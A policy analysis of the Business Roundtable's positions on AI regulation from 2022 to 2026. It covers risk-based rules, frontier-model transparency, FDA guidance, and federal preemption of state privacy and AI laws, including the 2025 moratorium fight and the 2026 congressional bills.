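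The Roundtable called the FDA's guidance on these plans "overly restrictive" and inconsistent with the agency's legal authority, because the guidance excludes certain types of application. Allowing plans in more types of application would let more companies update their products without a new review. The Roundtable did not name the excluded types or give an example of an update that the guidance had blocked.

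The FDA had finished its guidance for AI software in August 2025, two months before the Roundtable wrote. A separate document on medical devices generally was still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists completing it among the agency's top priorities for the year to September 2026. This shows that the FDA intends to finish the document, but not that it intends to loosen it, so this request cannot count as granted. AI is also among the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

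### What stayed and what changed

Much of the Roundtable's October 2025 response repeats its January 2022 recommendations. The proportional criterion, for example, keeps the phrase about focusing on bad actors almost word for word. Both documents support sandboxes and use-specific rules, and the Roundtable has praised NIST's voluntary risk framework in its letters since 2023.

The Business Roundtable's language on risk has become narrower. In July 2023 it warned against over-regulating AI that has no significant effect on individuals or does not "pose potential for societal harm", which implies that potential harm to society could justify a rule. By March 2025 it wanted rules to address "evidence-based, real-world threats rather than conjectural harm", and in October it rejected rules based on "speculative or generalized harms".

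In May 2025, in comments on the government's research strategy, the Business Roundtable asked the administration to "support and maintain" the US AI Safety Institute, saying that the institute's tests and guidelines would speed up trustworthy innovation. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The Roundtable's October response to OSTP mentions neither name. OSTP had asked about rules that hinder AI, not about which institutions to fund, so the omission doesn't show that the Roundtable had withdrawn its support.

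The language on diversity and bias changed more clearly. In July 2023 the Roundtable wrote at length about unfair bias, underserved communities and diverse development teams, partly because OSTP had asked directly about equity and civil rights. "Inclusion" was still among the principles in the February 2024 letter to NIST. In March 2025 the Roundtable said government datasets were useful for "reducing bias". It used nearly the same passage in October but replaced those words with a phrase about models that "better serve the public". The word "bias" does not appear in the October response, although the passage still describes the datasets as more representative of diverse populations.

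A change in OSTP's questions cannot explain the edit, because the rest of the passage is similar. The politics had changed between the two letters. The AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, so a lobby that wanted the White House's help had good reason to avoid the subject. The edit does not show that the Roundtable abandoned the Roadmap's principle on bias or that its members stopped testing for bias.

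### Dangers that arise before use

There is a strong case for the Roundtable's central principle, that rules should address demonstrable risks in particular uses. One company may use a language model to summarize meetings while another uses the same model to screen job applicants. A single rule for the model would probably be too strict for the first company or too weak for the second. A regulator that knows an industry is also better able to recognize harm there.

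AI safety advocates object that some dangers arise in the model before anyone uses it. A model can acquire the ability to break into computer networks, or to help someone make a biological weapon, while its developer is still training it. If a thief copies the model, or the developer publishes it for download, rules about lending and hiring will not stop a criminal from misusing it. An AI agent could also cause damage during the developer's own tests. Even in ordinary business, a flaw in one popular model can spread to thousands of products, and the deployers of those products cannot fix the flaw. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when harm is limited and reversible, but it is much harder to defend when the first clear case could be a disaster.

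The Roundtable has not answered this objection directly, but its October 2025 response contains a partial answer. The Business Roundtable asked the government to "encourage targeted transparency and accountability requirements for frontier models", and named three kinds of document:

- Model cards state what a model is for, how its developer tested it and how it performed.
- Evaluation disclosures make the results of a developer's tests available to others.
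- Safety and security frameworks typically set out which dangerous abilities a developer will look for and what precautions it will take if it finds them.

These documents describe a model regardless of its eventual use, so requiring them would be an exception to the context-specific criterion, though the Roundtable did not acknowledge this. It justified the proposal by saying that frontier models are harder to understand than others and that public trust would encourage adoption, but did not mention catastrophic misuse.

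Disclosure would help the many Roundtable members that deploy AI learn more about a model before buying it. It would also let outside researchers see whether a developer had tested for dangerous abilities. But a developer could publish an alarming test result and still release the model. The Roundtable cited a federal finding that many developers already produce disclosure documents, so the policy would mainly affect those that don't. The word "encourage" also leaves it unclear whether the Roundtable wants a legal duty. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, yet the Roundtable cited that law as an example when arguing for preemption.

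The Roundtable's risk-based criterion refers to "demonstrable" risks rather than "demonstrated" harm, which leaves room for stronger rules. A controlled test in which a model breaks into a network demonstrates a risk before anyone is harmed. The Roundtable has never said whether it accepts such tests as evidence. If it does, its criterion could support limits on the model itself.

In 2026 the Business Roundtable began to speak more openly about the risks of advanced models. On 2 June it welcomed Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity as a way to protect power, finance and other essential systems while supporting "the safe deployment of advanced models". It intended its August cybersecurity resources to help companies with risks "amplified by advanced AI models". The Roundtable now treats this danger as real, but the resources are voluntary and help the possible victims of an attack,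 without putting any duty on the developer whose model makes the attack easier.

The Roundtable has not taken a clear position on mandatory testing. In May 2025 it supported joint research by government and industry on automated red-teaming, in which software attacks a model to find its weaknesses, and on checks before and after deployment. Its three sets of comments in 2025 and its June 2026 statement neither request nor oppose mandatory tests before release. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409, apparently the order that the Roundtable had welcomed, as a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. In an August 2026 letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) argued that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating these models requires a law. The Roundtable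 has a reason to agree because it wants clear, predictable rules, but a law could also let the government delay a model that its members want to sell or use.

The Roundtable also appears to have made no public statement on the September 2026 accord between the White House and six AI companies. The latest entry in its *All Statements* dates from 22 August. The accord's independent audits go further than the self-assessments the group recommended in 2022. Members that deploy AI could benefit from audits of the models they buy, while members that develop it would have to pay for the audits and open their work to outsiders, so the group may find it difficult to agree on a position.

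## Why does the Roundtable want federal law to override state AI laws, and how far has it got?

The Roundtable argues that differing state AI laws raise costs, leave companies unsure what is legal and keep them from offering the same product nationwide. As of early December 2026, the US president agreed with the Roundtable, but no federal statute overrode state AI laws. The group has made much the same argument about privacy since 2018, and its letters on that subject give more detail about what it wants from federal preemption.

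### The campaign for one privacy law

In 2018 the Roundtable published a framework for a national consumer privacy law, and in September 2019, 51 chief executives wrote to the leaders of Congress asking them to pass such a law. It would give Americans the same rights over their personal data in every state and override state privacy laws.

The exact wording of preemption matters to the Roundtable. In 2024 two committee chairs proposed the American Privacy Rights Act, which would have displaced state laws "covered by" the federal one. The Roundtable argued in its *Letter on the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) that this was too weak and that the bill should displace laws "related to" it. If the federal law had rules on selling personal data but none on face recognition in shops, a state law on face recognition would probably survive under "covered by" but not under "related to". The Roundtable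 also objected to the bill's many exceptions and to its private right of action, which it expected to produce frivolous lawsuits and little relief for victims.

In its *Privacy Working Group* comments, sent to a House committee in April 2025, the Business Roundtable asked Congress to pass a national privacy law that would override every state and local rule on how companies collect, process or share personal information. The FTC would enforce the law. State attorneys general could also sue, but only in federal court and in coordination with the FTC, and companies would get a chance to correct violations. The Roundtable also wanted Congress to override state rules on "automated decision making", so a privacy law could remove some state AI rules even if Congress never passed an AI bill.

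The Roundtable supported its case with two cost estimates. One put the initial cost to California companies of complying with the state's privacy law at $55 billion. The other, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put the out-of-state costs of privacy laws above $1 trillion over ten years. Neither figure is the amount that preemption would save. The first covers a single law, and companies would still have to spend much of that money under a federal law with similar rights. The second is a forecast for 50 or more jurisdictions with their own privacy laws, and far fewer have passed one.

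In April 2026 House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, which was much closer to what the Roundtable wanted. The Chamber of Commerce and more than 50 other associations joined the Roundtable in welcoming it, according to *Business Associations Welcome Federal Data Privacy Legislation*. In its *Statement for the Record* for a hearing in about June, the Roundtable praised the bill because it "fully preempts state laws" and leaves enforcement to the FTC and attorneys general. It added that the sponsors had built on privacy laws that 1,119 Democrats and 1,449 Republicans in 20 state legislatures had voted for. That is good evidence that the bill is moderate, but it is also an argument for letting states legislate, because without them Congress would have had no tested laws to copy. The bill was still in committee when the hearing took place, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass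 it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

### The argument for one set of AI rules

The Business Roundtable made the same argument about AI in its October 2025 response to the White House science office. It wrote that overlapping state requirements raise the cost of researching and using AI and leave companies unsure of their duties. Companies also want to build AI into products "uniformly for all U.S.-based users", so a California law can affect what a customer in Ohio can buy. The Roundtable did not estimate these costs for AI or give an example of two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time.

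The Roundtable offered one number, saying that state legislators had introduced more than 1,100 AI bills by October 2025, nearly double the total for 2024. But a bill imposes no duties unless it becomes law, and most never do. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that also wants preemption, counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Even 131 new laws in a year are a lot for a company's lawyers to read, though few companies will have to follow all of them.

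CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption, rather than lower spending. Broadband Breakfast points out that the revenue estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

In its privacy comments, the Roundtable made a different and probably better argument. It wrote that if preemption is weak, one very strict state can in effect set the rules for the whole country, because cautious companies will follow the strictest rule everywhere. This is a reasonable complaint about democracy, since voters in Ohio have no say over California's legislature. But it is in tension with the complaint about cost. A company that follows the strictest state's rules everywhere has one product and one set of rules,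 so it is objecting to how strict those rules are.

The Roundtable's privacy and AI campaigns differ most in what they would give the public in place of state laws. On privacy it proposed a comprehensive national law, but on AI it wants "broad" preemption without such a law. Its one stated concession to the states is that federal policy should consider their existing rules for particular industries, such as insurance.

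### One hiring tool in four places

Suppose a retailer ranks job applicants with the same AI tool in Illinois, New York City, California and Texas. These are the main duties that apply specifically to such a tool:

| Place | What the retailer must do | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Tell people that it uses AI in hiring, and answer for discriminatory effects even if it did not intend them | January 2026 |
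| New York City | Get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants in advance | July 2023 |
| California | Keep the tool's data for four years, and answer for discriminatory effects | October 2025 |
| Texas | Avoid using AI with intent to discriminate; unequal results alone do not prove a violation | January 2026 |

In all four places, the retailer could audit the tool every year, notify all applicants and keep all records for four years. This single procedure would cover the specific duties in each place, but the retailer would have to do audits and paperwork in Texas that Texas does not require, and pay lawyers to watch for changes in the law. A large retailer can easily afford this, while a firm with 20 employees may decide not to use the tool.

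Two states could pass laws that conflict, so that no single version of a tool would be legal in both. For example, one could require the tool to select equal shares of different groups while the other bans any adjustment by group. The four sets of rules in the table do not conflict in this way.

Colorado is better evidence for the Roundtable's point about uncertainty. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024 that covered hiring, delayed it, and then replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A company that prepared carefully for the original act wasted some of that work. Federal rules change too, but if they replaced state laws, a company would have only one legislature to follow.

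### What California already requires of frontier developers

A footnote in the October response lists two California laws as examples of AI-specific state laws. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 53 is the frontier AI law.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new frontier model, a report on the model that includes a summary of its risk assessments. The Roundtable wants the federal government to encourage very similar documents, namely safety frameworks, model cards and evaluation disclosures, so it cannot have much objection to the content of this part of the law.

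SB 53 goes further by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, giving legal protection to employees who warn of serious dangers, and letting the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Roundtable's October response proposes none of these for frontier models. Protecting employees matters a great deal to some opponents of preemption. In Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a coalition told Congress that preemption would threaten the safeguards that insiders at AI companies had helped to win in the states.

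Few Roundtable members have to comply with SB 53, because most deploy AI models rather than develop them. The members that do develop models have a fair complaint about duplicate requirements, since New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws. A developer could have to report the same accident separately to several governments.

### The moratorium and the fear of a gap

In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal standard to replace them. In June the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) led a coalition letter that strongly supported the moratorium, arguing that small businesses were least able to deal with conflicting rules. NetChoice, a technology trade group, added in its *Letter to Senate Urging Support for Temporary Pause* that a pause would give the federal government time to develop a national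 approach. Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* that companies largely left the lobbying to the Chamber and to technology groups such as INCOMPAS.

The Roundtable's role is harder to establish. It wanted the bill for its tax provisions. Its list of statements shows that it applauded House passage on 22 May and, on 28 June, urged the Senate to pass the bill, which included the moratorium on both dates. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium and passed the rest of the bill. The Roundtable applauded that passage too, so its support for the bill clearly did not depend on the moratorium.

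No statement on that list has a title about the moratorium, and neither does any letter or report from the period on the Business Roundtable website. The group could still have lobbied senators for the moratorium without saying so publicly. Federal law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports on their spending and the bills they worked on, but they do not have to disclose which side they took.

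Opponents of the moratorium were much more visible. A bipartisan group of 260 state lawmakers, from all 50 states, asked Congress to drop it, a month after 40 state attorneys general had opposed it. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* reports that the lawmakers warned it would halt laws on subjects from consumer transparency to protections for artists, and leave states unable to respond as the technology develops. The National Women's Law Center Action Fund wrote to senators that, "with no federal protections in place", states had to be able to protect people from harms such as discrimination in hiring and housing. It thought even a shorter moratorium with exceptions would threaten these safeguards.

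The Roundtable partly answers this in its October response, where it says many existing regulations are "already well equipped" to govern AI, especially in heavily regulated industries. Existing law does cover much ordinary misconduct. For example, a retailer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks federal law whether a manager or a program makes the choice. But applicants are unlikely to complain if they don't know that a program made the choice, and the Illinois notice rule exists to tell them. Existing law is also a poor substitute for rules on frontier models, where the federal commitments of September 2026 are voluntary.

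Preemption is what business groups most want from an AI law, so it is the strongest incentive Congress can offer them to accept federal duties. If Congress overrides state laws before it sets those duties, companies will have much less reason to support a federal standard later. The Roundtable has asked for some federal rules, but its October response does not ask Congress to delay preemption until they are in place.

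### The December order and the March framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant program. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the order that day and asked Congress to make a national policy permanent. The Business Roundtable welcomed a different executive order, on shareholder proposals, on 12 December, but none of its statement titles refers to the AI order. There is little reason to read this as disapproval, since the Roundtable had listed executive action among the acceptable routes two months earlier.

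Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Butler is right that an order alone cannot do it, though lawsuits and the loss of grants can still pressure a state. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's original AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled. EPIC complained that the new version lacked many of the old safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but legislators had delayed the act in 2025, before either party sued.

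On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Kristen Silverberg welcomed it the same day in Business Roundtable's *Statement on Trump Administration’s National AI Legislative Framework* and asked for "bipartisan AI legislation that strengthens public trust". The statement emphasizes Congress more than the October response did, perhaps because the December order had shown how little a president can do alone. Broadband Breakfast reported that CCIA also welcomed the framework, while EPIC called it "light on protection".

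In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

### The 2026 bills and what deployers would gain

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on the use or deployment of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt AB 2013, and that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards, which would require published safety frameworks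 and carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

Unlike the moratorium, this draft would replace the state laws it removes with federal duties. Safety groups still opposed it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling" and stop states from dealing with new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding the states.

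The draft would do little for most Roundtable members. All four rules in the hiring example are about using AI, so they would stay in force, and the retailer would still have to track them. A developer would gain much more. The draft also applies its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which conflicts with the Roundtable's criterion that rules should cover companies of every size.

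Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Like the earlier bill, it exempts state rules for deployers. No title on the Business Roundtable website up to early October mentions either bill. Neither bill comes close to the "broad" preemption the group had requested.

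In September, Senate negotiators considered a larger bargain, with a draft that combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But the talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz also blocked a Democratic bill that would have required developers to give a new federal board access to their models at least 45 days before release, partly because he said federal standards for advanced AI must also deal with the patchwork of state laws (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

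### A federal floor

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal law but leave more protective ones in force. Under a federal floor, every frontier developer in the country would have to publish a safety framework, and California could still require an audit.

A federal floor would largely address the fear of a gap in protection, because no state would lose a stronger protection and people in states without any AI law would gain one. It would do much less to reduce the patchwork of state laws, since states could still pass stricter rules. In its 2024 privacy letter, the Roundtable complained that weak preemption would preserve "a fractured regulatory environment", and by that reasoning a floor would be a poor result. It would still bring some uniformity if most states passed nothing stricter.

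It can also be hard to tell which of two laws protects people more. Suppose federal law requires a developer to report incidents confidentially within three days, and a state requires public reports within ten. The federal report arrives sooner, but the state report reaches the businesses that use the model. Companies could spend years in court before they knew whether the state law still applied.

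Other business groups have proposed narrower preemption. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* presented a coalition's case for temporarily displacing certain state AI laws while Congress works on a lasting framework. The software trade group BSA (2026) suggested that Congress preempt state law only on issues where it adopts a national approach. If Congress passed rules on frontier safety, for example, state hiring laws would be unaffected. BSA's version avoids most of the gap that the moratorium would have created, although a weak federal rule could still replace a strong state one.

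Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state AI laws. The Roundtable may then have to choose between a federal minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in force and no federal AI law.
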